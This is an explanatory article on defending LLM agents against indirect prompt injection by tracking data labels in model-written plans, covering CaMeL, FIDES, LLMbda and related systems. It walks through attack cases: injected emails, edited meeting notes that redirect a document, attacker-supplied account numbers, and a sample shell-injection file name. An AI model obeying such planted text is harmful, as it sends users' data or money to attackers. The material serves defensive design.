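# Tracking variable dependencies in model-written plans with an interpreter

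## Plans written as code, and what can go wrong with them

In some AI agents, a language model writes the plan for a whole task as a short program before any step runs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line, records which values were computed from which others, and blocks any step that would send a value somewhere it should not go. This record-keeping is a form of taint tracking, a computer security technique that predates language models by decades. Agents use it to limit what an attacker can achieve by planting text in the emails, files and web pages they handle.

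### Agents, tools and injected text

An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) describes such applications as taking instructions in everyday language, reasoning about the task and dealing with outside systems through fixed interfaces. These interfaces are called tools, and they are functions that search a mailbox, read a file or send a message. A model only produces text, so it cannot run a function itself. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the developer Simon Willison explains how a tool call gets around this. Developers prompt the model to output a line in a fixed form whenever the task needs, say, a mailbox search. Ordinary code detects that line, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt.

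Most agents make tool calls in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software sends the model the conversation so far, runs whatever tool call the model returns, appends the result and repeats until the model gives a final answer. Each round, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and all the tool results into a single string.

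Prompt injection exploits that single string. Suppose someone sends the user an email telling the assistant to delete all the user's mail, and the user then asks for a summary of the latest messages. The model may treat the sentence in the email as a request and output the call that deletes everything. This is usually called indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives inside outside data. The term "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison misleading. According to its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, detectors, special training and markers around data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The centre prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a component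 that someone without authority can trick into using its own authority. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the centre's warning that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be completely preventable.

The problem is current. In the *INFUSE* benchmark (October 2026), an average of 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded across the models tested, as judged by a model. The same month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails with text aimed at AI assistants as well as at people.

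### Two models, one of them without tools

A filter that recognises malicious text is a weak defence, because even if it catches 99% of attacks, an attacker can look for the 1% it misses. Asking the user to approve every action is also weak, because people learn to click "OK" out of habit. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a line of work in which data is treated according to its provenance, or where it came from, instead of its content.

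In a 2023 post, Willison proposed an early design of this kind, the dual-LLM (large language model) pattern. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an injection may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, which the controller carries out. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller fills in the real text, runs the quarantined model on it and stores the result as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model, which has access to the tools, never receives the text of the email or the summary,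 either of which could carry an injection. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also depends on the user's message containing no hostile text, so an attacker can bypass the quarantine by tricking the user into pasting some into the request.

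In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind built on the pattern in a system called CaMeL. The main change, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, is that the privileged model turns the request into a program instead of issuing one action at a time. The program is written in a restricted form of Python, a language that models write well. This program is the plan, and the model that writes it is the planner model. A custom interpreter takes over the controller's work.

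A planner model that commits to a plan before seeing the user's to-do list cannot write the calls that would complete the items on it. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent when no single sequence of calls and final response solves it for all possible data. Their system, FIDES, therefore lets the planner model read a variable's contents when necessary, and restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

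### A plan for sending Bob a document

One request that Willison reproduces from the CaMeL paper runs, slightly reworded: "send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting; his address and the document's name are in the notes". A plan for it could look like this:

```python
notes    = read_file("meeting_notes.txt")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Find the name of the document Bob wants", notes)
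document = read_file(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner model writes all five lines from the user's request and a list of the available tools, before anyone has opened the notes. Suppose another meeting participant can edit the notes and adds a sentence telling the assistant to forward the last fifty emails to an outside address. Line 1 fetches that sentence, and lines 2 and 3 pass it to the quarantined model. The emails are not forwarded, because no line of the plan forwards emails and the quarantined model has no tool for doing so.

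But the same participant can replace Bob's address with their own. Every line then runs as the planner model wrote it, and the document goes to the attacker. They can also leave the real address in place and add an instruction for the quarantined model to return a different one, which it may well follow. Line 3 is vulnerable in the same way, so if the notes name the salary list as the document Bob wanted, line 4 reads that list. Whoever edits the notes can choose both the file and the recipient without changing the plan. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with pointing out this flaw in his pattern, which he had not noticed in the two years since he proposed it.

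An attack can change which calls a plan makes or the arguments passed to them. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe this as the difference between control flow and data flow, and write that "fixing control flow does not fix information flow". In their example, a user has an agent retrieve an invoice and later pay it. The agent makes the right calls in the right order, but the account number on the invoice belongs to the attacker. Girrens and Wang add that this kind of attack needs no malicious instruction. A detector that looks for suspicious commands would therefore miss a well-formed account number.

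Reading the plan does not expose such an attack either. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to list the doors that an employee named Emma may open. The agent calls a tool that should return Emma's passkey, but an attacker controls the tool and makes it return John's. The agent then puts the passkey into a database query, which is correct and runs without error but returns the doors that John may open.

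Fixing the choice of calls gives more protection when the tools are narrow. An attacker who controls the arguments to `send_email` can still only send email. If a tool ran any command it received as text, an attacker who controlled that text could do almost anything, just as if they had controlled the choice of calls.

An attacker can also reach the planner model through tool names and descriptions, which the planner has to process in order to use the tools. Girrens and Wang treat malicious tool descriptions as a separate attack surface. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions, the user and the models are trustworthy, and that the attacker controls only data that tools fetch from untrusted sources.

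### Labels, sources and sinks

To stop an attack on arguments, the interpreter has to record that `address` came from the notes. It does this with a label, a tag on a value that shows where the value came from, how far to trust it or who may read it. Labelled data enters the plan at a source, such as the `read_file` call on line 1. A sink is a tool call through which data can have an effect or leave, here `send_email`. Taint tracking passes labels from inputs to results while the program runs.

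Labels are mostly used to track confidentiality (who may learn a value) and integrity (who may have influenced it). The two vary independently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data. On line 5 of the plan, integrity fails if the attacker chose the address in `to`, and confidentiality fails if `attachment` is a private document being sent to a stranger.

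The mathematics of labels comes from Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. She gives every object a security class and defines information as flowing from one class to another whenever information in the first affects the value of information in the second. A relation specifies which classes may flow into which, and "A may flow into B" is now written A ⊑ B. An operator, now called the join and written ⊔, gives the class of any result computed from two values.

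Denning then argues that consistency alone settles most of the structure. A program may always copy a value to itself, so A ⊑ A. If A may flow into B and B into C, then A may flow into C, because otherwise a program could get around the ban with two legal copies. Two classes that may each flow into the other are the same class. The join A ⊔ B must be at least as restrictive as A and as B. If a program may execute `c := a + b`, it may also execute `c := a`, since the two are equivalent when `b` is zero. The join must be no more restrictive than that, since anything that may receive `a` and `b` separately may receive their combination. With a finite number of classes and a lowest one, the result is a lattice.

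One of her examples takes a set of properties (medical, financial, criminal) and makes every subset a class. Data may flow only to places that have at least its own properties. Garby and colleagues use the same construction with two properties, U for untrusted and S for secret, which yields four labels:

| Label | Meaning | A source that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| { } | trusted and public | the user's request |
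| {U} | untrusted and public | a page on the open web |
| {S} | trusted and secret | a company database that outsiders cannot edit |
| {U, S} | untrusted and secret | private meeting notes that several people can edit |

Data may move from { } to {U} or to {S}, and from either of these to {U, S}, but never back, and not between {U} and {S}. The join is the union, so a text that combines a web page with a database record carries {U, S}. "Untrusted" sits above "trusted" because height in the lattice measures how many restrictions apply to a value, and an untrusted value is barred from more places. The notes in Bob's case have the label {U, S}, and so does the address that line 2 takes from them. If the rule for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter can stop line 5 or ask the user first.

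A "secret" label is often too coarse for real systems. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a label that lists the people who may read a value. The join of two labels keeps only the people who may read both inputs. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. These labels let a system send Bob a document he may read while still blocking it from going to the attacker.

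### Why a program is easier to follow than a conversation

Labels can also be attached to an ordinary agent loop, without a program. But the model chooses a recipient after processing the entire conversation, and its output doesn't show which messages affected the choice, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. In the simplest tracker that Costa and colleagues describe, the conversation carries the join of the labels of all its messages, and any tool call that the model then requests inherits that label. One untrusted email therefore makes the conversation and every later call untrusted, including a call whose arguments the user typed out in full. FIDES avoids much of this by storing results like that email in variables, as in the dual-LLM pattern, so that the planner model handles only the variables' names.

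Another approach is to estimate how much each part of the conversation influenced the output, but the estimates can conflict. *GIF* (2026) presents one such estimator and tests it on a case where a calendar entry contains an injected instruction to email an attacker's address. The agent emailed that address, but not with the text the attacker wanted, and the benchmark recorded the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the recipient address to the injected text. RTBAS, which also estimates influence, attributed the address mainly to neutral context and missed the malicious flow.

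In the five-line plan, the same question can be answered by hand in a few seconds. The recipient is `address`, line 2 computes `address` from `notes`, and line 1 reads `notes` from a file. An interpreter can record these dependencies as it runs, because it has each operation's inputs when it produces the result. It still can't see inside the quarantined model, so it has to treat `address` as depending on everything in the notes. But that assumption now covers a single call with two known inputs, whereas in a conversation it would cover the whole history. Branches and loops make the tracing harder, because a value can determine which lines run without appearing in any of them.

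## How an interpreter records which values depend on which

An interpreter runs the plan one operation at a time and stores a label with each result, computed from the labels of the inputs. When the plan reaches `send_email`, the interpreter can check the label already stored with `address`, which gives the same answer as tracing `address` by hand from the end of the plan backwards.

### From text to tree

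The interpreter first parses the plan, which means working out how the parts of each line nest inside one another. The result is a syntax tree. In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL researchers explain that they parse plans with `ast`, a library built into Python, and then interpret the tree recursively, one node at a time. Line 2 of the plan for Bob gives this tree:

```
assign to address
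└── call ask_quarantined
    ├── literal "Find Bob's email address"
    └── variable notes
```

"Recursively" means that the interpreter evaluates whatever lies below a node before the node itself. Here it takes the literal, looks up `notes`, makes the call with both, and stores the result under the name `address`. An ordinary interpreter gets a value from each of these steps. An interpreter that tracks dependencies gets a pair, made up of a value and its label. Reduced to three kinds of node, its central function could look like this:

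```python
def evaluate(node, variables):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant):     # a literal such as 5 or "hello"
        return node.value, set()
    if isinstance(node, ast.Name):         # a variable
        return variables[node.id]
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp):        # arithmetic such as a + b
        left, left_label = evaluate(node.left, variables)
        right, right_label = evaluate(node.right, variables)
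        return compute(node.op, left, right), left_label | right_label
    raise NotSupported(node)
```

Each label here is a set, such as {U, S} for untrusted and secret data, and `|` forms the union of two sets. A full interpreter has a case for every construct it supports. Any plan that uses a construct without a tracking rule stops with an error at the last line.

Because the interpreter works on a tree, it also labels results that are never given a name. A planner model might combine lines 1 and 2 into `ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", read_file("meeting_notes.txt"))`. The interpreter then evaluates the inner call first and passes its value and label directly to the outer call.

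### Labels for ordinary operations

Most of the cases follow one rule. If an operation f computes a result from a and b, then

label(f(a, b)) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

where ⊔ is the join, which for sets of properties is the union. This rule covers explicit flows, the dependencies that arise when a program uses one value to compute another. It does not cover dependencies that arise because a value decides which lines run.

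A literal has no inputs, so it gets the lowest label, { }. This label is justified because the planner model wrote the literal from the user's request, before any outside data came in. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks CaMeL plans before they run and classifies literals as trusted. Garby and colleagues do much the same in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language they designed for agents. There, any value without an explicit label counts as trusted and public, so programmers only have to label secrets and untrusted data.

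A variable has the label of the value it currently holds. If a plan stores an untrusted web page in `text` and later runs `text = "hello"`, the label of `text` becomes { }, because `text` no longer contains anything from the page.

The interpreter labels the result of an arithmetic operation with the join of its operands' labels. If `amount` is a whole number from an emailed invoice, it is untrusted, and so is `amount + 5`. `amount * 0` is also untrusted, even though it is always zero, because the interpreter combines the labels without considering what the operation does with the values.

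String formatting follows the same rule, which matters because plans use it to put data into prompts. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) reproduce a plan by GPT-5.2 that contains the expression `f"Summarize the following: {raw_info}"`. Python replaces the part in braces with the contents of `raw_info`. The resulting string takes the join of all its parts, so if `raw_info` is untrusted, the whole string is untrusted, including the words the planner model wrote. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter got this wrong and treated untrusted values as trusted once a plan had inserted them into a string.

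For lists and dictionaries, the designer has to decide where to put the labels. Suppose a plan builds a contact record from a name that the user typed and an address that came from an email. A single label for the whole record would make the name untrusted too, while a label on each element keeps the name trusted. The container still needs its own label because its size can carry information. For example, the length of a list of search results reveals how many emails the search returned, whatever they contain. LLMbda labels both the container and each element.

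When a plan reads an element from a container, the interpreter gives the result the labels of the container, the position or field name, and the element itself. For example, if `i` comes from an untrusted email, `contacts[i]` takes on the email's label because the sender chose which contact the plan uses, even though every contact in the list may be genuine.

Sometimes a plan passes a whole record to something that cannot keep the record's parts separate, such as a prompt. The interpreter then has to join every label inside the record, however deeply nested. Garby and colleagues define an operation called `flatten` for this, which removes the inner labels and puts their join on the outside. The contact record would become a single text with the label {U}.

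When a program calls an ordinary function, such as one that sorts a list, the result's label is the join of the labels of all the arguments. A method call also includes the label of the object it belongs to, so `text.upper()` has the label of `text`. This rule is for functions that the interpreter cannot look into, where the safe assumption is that every argument affected the result. An interpreter can be more precise if it can run the function's own code. When an LLMbda program calls a function, the interpreter substitutes the labelled arguments into the function's body and evaluates the body by the usual rules. A trusted function that ignores its argument and returns 5 then gives a trusted 5 even if the argument was untrusted, whereas joining the labels would make the 5 untrusted.

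Each result takes on the labels of its inputs, which already include the labels of their own inputs. Applying these rules line by line therefore gives a value the same label as tracing it back through every operation to its sources and joining their labels. Because the join is a union, neither the order of the operations nor repeated use of a source changes the label.

### What tools and models add

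A tool brings in data that was not among its arguments, so its output needs a further label:

label(tool(a)) = label(a) ⊔ the tool's own label

The second part is the source label. An interpreter cannot infer this label from the plan, so someone has to configure it for each tool, and sometimes for each item the tool returns. If a developer mistakenly marks a shared file as trusted, the interpreter will pass that label on to every value computed from the file.

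The interpreter includes a tool call's arguments among the result's dependencies even when the tool is reliable. For example, `read_file(doc_name)` returns different text depending on `doc_name`, so an attacker who can influence the name can also influence which text comes back, even if nobody has tampered with the files.

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL gives each value a label with two parts. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may read it. Sources accumulate with each operation, while readers can be removed but never added.

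Labels can be more specific than this. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system in which each label is the name of a private data item, such as "passport number". GAAP stores each item with its name in a database and adds an entry only after the user confirms it. This guards against errors such as labeling a social security number "date of birth", which would make the system check the wrong permission.

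GAAP also labels data that outside services return. Each tool has an annotation that describes what its output may contain. An airline's service, for example, may return the user's passport number but never their password in plain text. GAAP combines these annotations with a log of what the user has already disclosed to each service. If the agent gave the airline a passport number at check-in and later fetches the confirmation, GAAP labels the confirmation "passport number" because it may contain that number.

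The interpreter treats a call to the quarantined model like any other function it cannot look into. The answer takes the join of everything in the prompt, including the question, the data and any instructions about the format. This holds even when the plan requires a strict format, such as a valid email address, because an attacker's address also meets that requirement.

Designers differ on whether a model's output should get a label of its own. In LLMbda, the answer takes the label of the text the model received, so an answer based entirely on trusted text is trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues use four ranks, from most to least trusted: trusted, user-supplied, untrusted, and quarantined-model output. A derived value gets the least trusted rank among its inputs. The quarantined model's output ranks below even raw web pages, whatever the model was given. This is more cautious, because a model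 can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. But a rule requiring trusted data will reject everything that has passed through the quarantined model.

### The plan for Bob, traced

Suppose the user, Bob and a colleague named Carol can all read and edit the meeting notes. Only the user and Bob can read the document, and only the user can edit it. The file store therefore gives the notes the source label {U, S} and the document the source label {S}. The table traces the plan with these labels and with CaMeL-style lists of sources and readers. The literals are trusted and public, so they add nothing.

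| Statement | Label | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `notes = read_file("meeting_notes.txt")` | {U, S} | notes file | user, Bob, Carol |
| 2. `address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)` | {U, S} | notes file, quarantined model | user, Bob, Carol |
| 3. `doc_name = ask_quarantined("Find the name of the document Bob wants", notes)` | {U, S} | notes file, quarantined model | user, Bob, Carol |
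| 4. `document = read_file(doc_name)` | {U, S} | notes file, quarantined model, document file | user, Bob |
| 5. `send_email(to=address, attachment=document)` | {U, S} for both arguments | as in rows 2 and 4 | as in rows 2 and 4 |

In row 4, the U in the label comes from `doc_name`, since only the user can edit the document itself. Carol is no longer among the readers because she may read the notes but not the document.

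If Carol replaces Bob's address in the notes with her own, every entry in the table stays the same. The labels show that somebody who can edit the notes could have chosen the recipient, which is true even when the address is correct, so they can't show whether an attack has taken place. If Carol instead changes the name of the document to the salary list, only row 4 and the attachment in row 5 change, since they now have the sources and readers of the salary list. A rule at the sink can use the change in document labels, but it has to treat Bob's address and Carol's address alike.

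Real plans usually take more steps. Microsoft's *Dromedary*, an open-source replication of CaMeL, includes a recorded run in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The planner model's program fetches the list of emails, takes the last one, and inserts its subject and body into a prompt. The quarantined model returns a small record, and the program copies the address from that record into a list of recipients. Losing the label at any of these steps would let the reminder through. The interpreter blocks the call to send it and returns an error that identifies the tool `get_received_emails` as the untrusted source and suggests searching the contacts.

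The user then asked the agent to look Bob up by name. The new plan searched the contacts, took the first match, read its address and sent the reminder. Both plans read the address from a record in a list, but Dromedary's policy accepts addresses from the contact search and rejects those from received emails.

### The same run as a graph

Instead of adding up labels, an interpreter can store each value as a node in a graph and draw an arrow to it from every value that went into it. The five-line plan gives this graph:

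```
notes file ──> notes ──┬──> address ───────────────────> send_email (to)
                       │
                       └──> doc_name ──┐

├──> document ──> send_email (attachment)
                          file store ──┘
```

Anyone who has the graph can compute a value's label by following the arrows back to its sources and joining their labels. The labels are not enough to reconstruct the graph, because many different graphs produce the same labels.

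For example, both arguments of `send_email` have the label {U, S}, but the notes affected them in different ways. The address is text taken from the notes. The document is a file that the user wrote, and the notes only determined which file it was. The graph also shows that both arguments depend on the same notes, so one edit to the notes could change both the recipient and the attachment. The labels alone don't show whether the arguments depend on the same file.

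A graph also makes corrections easier. If the user reads the notes and confirms that they are correct, the interpreter can use the graph to mark that source as trusted and recompute everything that depends on it. With a single label, the interpreter cannot determine whether the U on `document` came only from the notes or also from a second untrusted source, so it has to leave the U in place. A list of source names, as in CaMeL or GAAP, is a compromise that preserves where a value came from but not the steps in between.

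The disadvantage of a graph is that it grows with every operation, while a label made from a fixed set of properties stays small however long the plan runs. Code for graphs is also harder to write. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a Python prototype of about 910 lines for controlling tool calls. Most of its complexity is in building the graph and enforcing rules on it. The prototype also includes a flat tracker, which has no graph, only for comparison.

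CaMeL uses both methods. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, its interpreter maintains a data-flow graph and attaches sources and readers to each value. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that when a plan calls a tool, CaMeL's rules can use the labels of the arguments and of the values those arguments depend on.

### Why not run ordinary Python with tagged strings?

Python lets programmers define their own kinds of string, so a plan could run in ordinary Python on strings that carry their labels. *A Taint Mode for Python via a Library* (Conti and Russo, 2010) presents such a system, about 300 lines long, for finding security holes in web applications. One example is a script that emails people their files by building an operating system command from an address and a file name that the user supplies. A user who enters `/etc/passwd ; rm -rf /` as the file name would get a file with information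 about the system's accounts and then run a command that deletes files.

The library defines a variant of Python's string type with the same methods and an added set of tags. Each method computes its usual result and attaches the tags of all its inputs. The four default tags each stand for a kind of attack the data might contain, such as SQL injection or operating system commands. Data from outside the program starts with all four. A function that makes text safe against one kind of attack removes only the matching tag, and a sink raises an alarm if the tag it checks for is still present. In the example, the command has tags from both the address and the file name, so the sink raises an alarm before the command runs.

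Making every operation use the tagged type takes some care. In `"Hello " + name`, the left string is ordinary, and its addition method returns a string without tags. Conti and Russo therefore give tagged strings a "reflected" addition method, which Python uses when the tagged string is on the right.

Other operations still lose tags. The function `len` normally returns an untagged number, so the library replaces it, along with two functions that convert between characters and numbers. Python does not allow variants of its true/false type, so comparison results have no tags. The function `repr`, which turns an object into printable text, can produce an untagged copy. Conti and Russo could not fix this because redefining the method behind it caused infinite recursion. The library tags the elements of a list but not the list, so a program could hide a number in the list's length. Tags can also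 disappear when a program passes a value to an outside library or to code in another language.

Conti and Russo accept these gaps because they assume that programmers are honest and only make mistakes. A planner model that has read only the user's request is in a similar position, so the assumption partly carries over to agents. But even honest plans would routinely lose tags through formatted strings such as `f"Summarize the following: {raw_info}"`, which Python added in 2016, six years after the library. Python's standard interpreter joins the pieces of these strings in C code that returns an ordinary string even when one of the pieces has a tag. Plans use formatted strings for most of their calls to the quarantined model, where tracking matters most.

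Modifying the standard interpreter would avoid this, since every operation goes through it. In 2008, Nicole King published a patch that added a taint mode to Python 3.0. Forgeot d'Arc (2008), replying on a Python mailing list, called the patch huge. He thought that every function returning a Python object needed changes, and that checking them all would be very difficult. He recommended looking at PyPy, another implementation of Python, which already had a taint option in about 300 lines of code. Conti and Russo add that developers would probably have to adapt such changes for each new release.

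A custom interpreter for a small part of Python has far fewer cases to get right than a tagging library. It also fails more safely, because it stops the plan when it has no rule for a construct, whereas a tagging library with no rule for an operation lets it run and silently loses the tag. The interpreter's rules can still be wrong, as CaMeL's handling of strings shows.

### What the restrictions leave out

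CaMeL's version of Python excludes some common constructs, including `while` loops of arbitrary length and unrestricted `break` statements, which leave a loop early. Tallam and Miller (2025) argue in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that this version is not restrictive enough. They object that it still inherits dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection, which make it hard to analyse a plan in advance or to guarantee anything about its information flow.

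Reflection lets a program look up its own parts while it runs. For example, `getattr(contact, field)` reads whichever field the variable `field` names, so a person reading the plan can't tell which field that will be. The function `eval` runs a string as code, so if the string comes from an email, the sender can choose what code the program runs.

If a plan runs `int(text)` and the text isn't a number, Python raises an exception and jumps to the code that handles the error. What happens there depends on `text`, even if that code never mentions it.

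With dynamic typing, a variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next. An interpreter can handle this because it has access to the actual value as the plan runs. A tool that checks the plan before it runs has to account for every type the variable might have.

Changes to shared objects are a further difficulty:

```python
recipients = ["alice@example.com"]
others = recipients
others.append(address)
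```

The second line gives the same list a second name instead of copying it. After the third line, `recipients` also contains the untrusted address, although no line has changed `recipients` by name. An interpreter that stores one label per variable name would still treat `recipients` as trusted. It has to attach labels to the list and its elements instead, so that the labels are the same under either name.

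### Python or a new language

Dromedary runs plans in Python, as CaMeL does. Its interpreter keeps separate records of where data came from and how sensitive it is. Dromedary also works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. It is a demonstration, and Microsoft warns against using it in production. The developer is considering rewriting the interpreter in Rust to make it faster and more robust.

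The main objection to restricted Python is that nobody has written down exactly what a plan means. Garby and colleagues point out that the only definition of CaMeL's tracking rules is the Python code of its interpreter, which is difficult to audit. Tallam and Miller propose replacing restricted Python with a small, purpose-built language. Its loops would have a fixed limit, and programs could call functions but could not pass them as values or use reflection. Labels would be part of the type system, so software could reject a forbidden flow before the plan ran, as it does in FlowCaml, an older research language. They do not build this language, so they have no evidence of how well models would write it.

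GAAP uses a language that Stanley and colleagues designed only for tool calls. They argue that this approach suits personal assistants because such assistants mostly use services with well-defined interfaces. A coding agent that makes up its own commands as it goes would be much harder to track.

LLMbda is also a new language, but it has few of the restrictions that Tallam and Miller ask for. It has no static types, it treats functions as values, and its programs can repeat steps without limit. They can also prompt a model for new code and run it. But the only existing data a program can change is its conversation with the model, so the problem with shared lists does not arise.

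That conversation also has a label, and one untrusted web page would make every later reply untrusted, as in an ordinary agent loop. Programs can avoid this with two commands. `fork` runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation, then returns to the original. `clear` empties the current conversation. To quarantine a web page, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy and sends the page there. The reply has the label {U}, but the main conversation keeps its earlier label. CaMeL builds the quarantined model into its architecture, whereas in LLMbda it is a short function that programmers can change.

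Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked mathematical proofs. The interpreter is a recursive function, like the short Python one above, with a limit on the number of steps. The proofs about information flow apply to this function itself, so there is no separate implementation that could deviate from the rules. The proofs don't depend on what the model replies, so they also hold for code that an attacker has influenced. Fixed loop limits and static types make a plan easier to check before it runs, but an interpreter can track flows reliably without them, which weakens part of the case for a more restricted language.

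A new language is harder for the planner model to write, because the model was trained on a great deal of Python and no LLMbda. In one example from Garby and colleagues, a program prompts GPT-5.2 to write a factorial function, a beginner's exercise, and includes a summary of the syntax. The model needed three attempts to produce code that parsed. LLMbda also has no built-in error handling, so an agent written in it cannot recover from many of the errors that a Python program could catch.

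## How recorded dependencies decide whether a tool call may run

When a plan reaches a tool call, the interpreter has already computed the arguments and their labels. Before it runs the tool, it passes the tool's name, the arguments and the labels to a policy. The policy allows the call, denies it or has the interpreter ask the user.

Nikolaou and colleagues describe a CaMeL policy as an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI and other agent software, adds the option of asking a person. No model takes part in the decision. Injected text can change a value, but it can't change the value's label or create an exception to the policy.

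Some facts that a policy needs are available only when the call is about to run. Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel looks up the channel's current members at that moment. Trust can also depend on details of the data. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a calendar event's description may be trusted if the user wrote it but not if someone else did.

### Integrity: who influenced an argument

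An integrity rule lists the arguments that may depend only on trusted sources. CaMeL's rule for changing a password, slightly adapted from the version that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce, is short:

```python
def password_policy(tool, args):
    if is_trusted(args["password"]):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The password does not come from the user.")
```

A new password passes if the user typed it into the request but fails if the quarantined model found it in an email, because whoever wrote the email could then log in to the account.

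Developers have to decide which arguments need this protection. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a messaging tool's recipient to be trusted but letting the message draw on untrusted text, such as web search results. This stops an attacker from redirecting the message. Garby and colleagues use the opposite rule in one of their examples, where an email's subject and body must be trusted but its recipient need not be, so that an attacker can't write an email in the user's name.

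Garby and colleagues also wrote a banking agent in LLMbda, called Randori, with these rules:

| Tool | Arguments that must be trusted | Arguments the recipient must be allowed to read |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money` | recipient | amount, subject, date |
| `schedule_transaction` | amount | none |
| `update_scheduled_transaction` | recipient, amount | none |
| `update_password` | new password | none |

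They describe these rules as simpler and less strict than CaMeL's. For example, the rule for scheduling a payment does not check the recipient, so the interpreter would allow a payment to an account number from an attacker's invoice even if it had tracked that number correctly.

### Confidentiality: who may read the result

For confidentiality, a message may go out if everyone who would receive it is among the permitted readers of its contents.

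In the plan for Bob, the attachment's readers are the user and Bob, so the rule allows emailing it to Bob but not to Carol. If Carol replaces Bob's address in the notes with her own, this rule alone keeps the document from her.

Under this rule, she could still interfere in other ways, such as by changing the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, so that he receives the wrong file. Costa and colleagues point out that a confidentiality rule does not prevent prompt injection but limits the damage, because no data goes to people who are not allowed to read it.

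The rule also catches unintended leaks. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet supposed to know the figures, has asked about them. A reply that draws on both emails may be read only by the readers they share, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be a reader of both and the agent could send the reply.

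Microsoft's policy for Teams channels is more lenient. If the agent has handled only trusted data, it may post even when some channel members aren't authorized to read the content. If it has handled untrusted data, it may post only when every member is authorized. Otherwise, the system asks the user and lists the people who would gain access. This is a form of robust declassification, in which a program may release secret data but an attacker can't trigger the release. Costa and colleagues reason that a release in a trusted context is presumably intentional, but this is a generous assumption because a language model can choose the wrong channel without an attacker's influence.

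### When a rule refuses what the user asked for

Suppose the rule for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient. Line 5 of the plan then fails, because `address` came from notes that Carol can edit. The policy refuses the call even if the address is Bob's, and even though the user asked for this email and said where to find the address. Nikolaou and colleagues use almost the same case, in which a quarantined model extracts Bob's address from a channel's messages and a rule blocks the message to him.

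A new plan can sometimes take the address from the user's contacts instead, as in the Dromedary run. If the address isn't there, the agent can ask the user to confirm. To keep such requests rare, Microsoft recommends asking only when a call would break a rule. The agent can also use the labels to show the address and explain that it came from notes that Carol can edit, rather than just asking whether to send an email. This helps if the user recognises Bob's address, but a user who has never seen it has little basis for deciding.

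### Endorsement

Another option is endorsement, an explicit step that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. LLMbda has a command for this, called `endorse`. In the Python of the running example, line 2 would become:

```python
address = endorse(ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes))
```

The address stays the same, but its label changes from {U, S} to {S}, so line 5 passes the integrity rule. Because endorsement does not check the address, the plan accepts whatever address the quarantined model returns. It therefore matters who can endorse a value and when.

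In Randori, the planner model writes any endorsements into the plan before it sees outside data, so an injection can't add one. Garby and colleagues justify these endorsements by what the user has delegated. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file has chosen to rely on that file. But the planner model may also endorse values the user never meant to trust, and LLMbda does not prevent this. In Garby and colleagues' tests, the only attacks that succeeded against Randori replaced the contents of a file the plan had endorsed.

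Attackers might also try to get a model that reads their text to write code containing an endorsement. LLMbda allows programs to run such code, but the endorsement has no effect. The interpreter keeps a program-counter label, which combines the labels of everything that led execution to the current statement, and adds it to the result of each endorsement. If untrusted text influenced the code, this label contains U, so the endorsed value is still untrusted.

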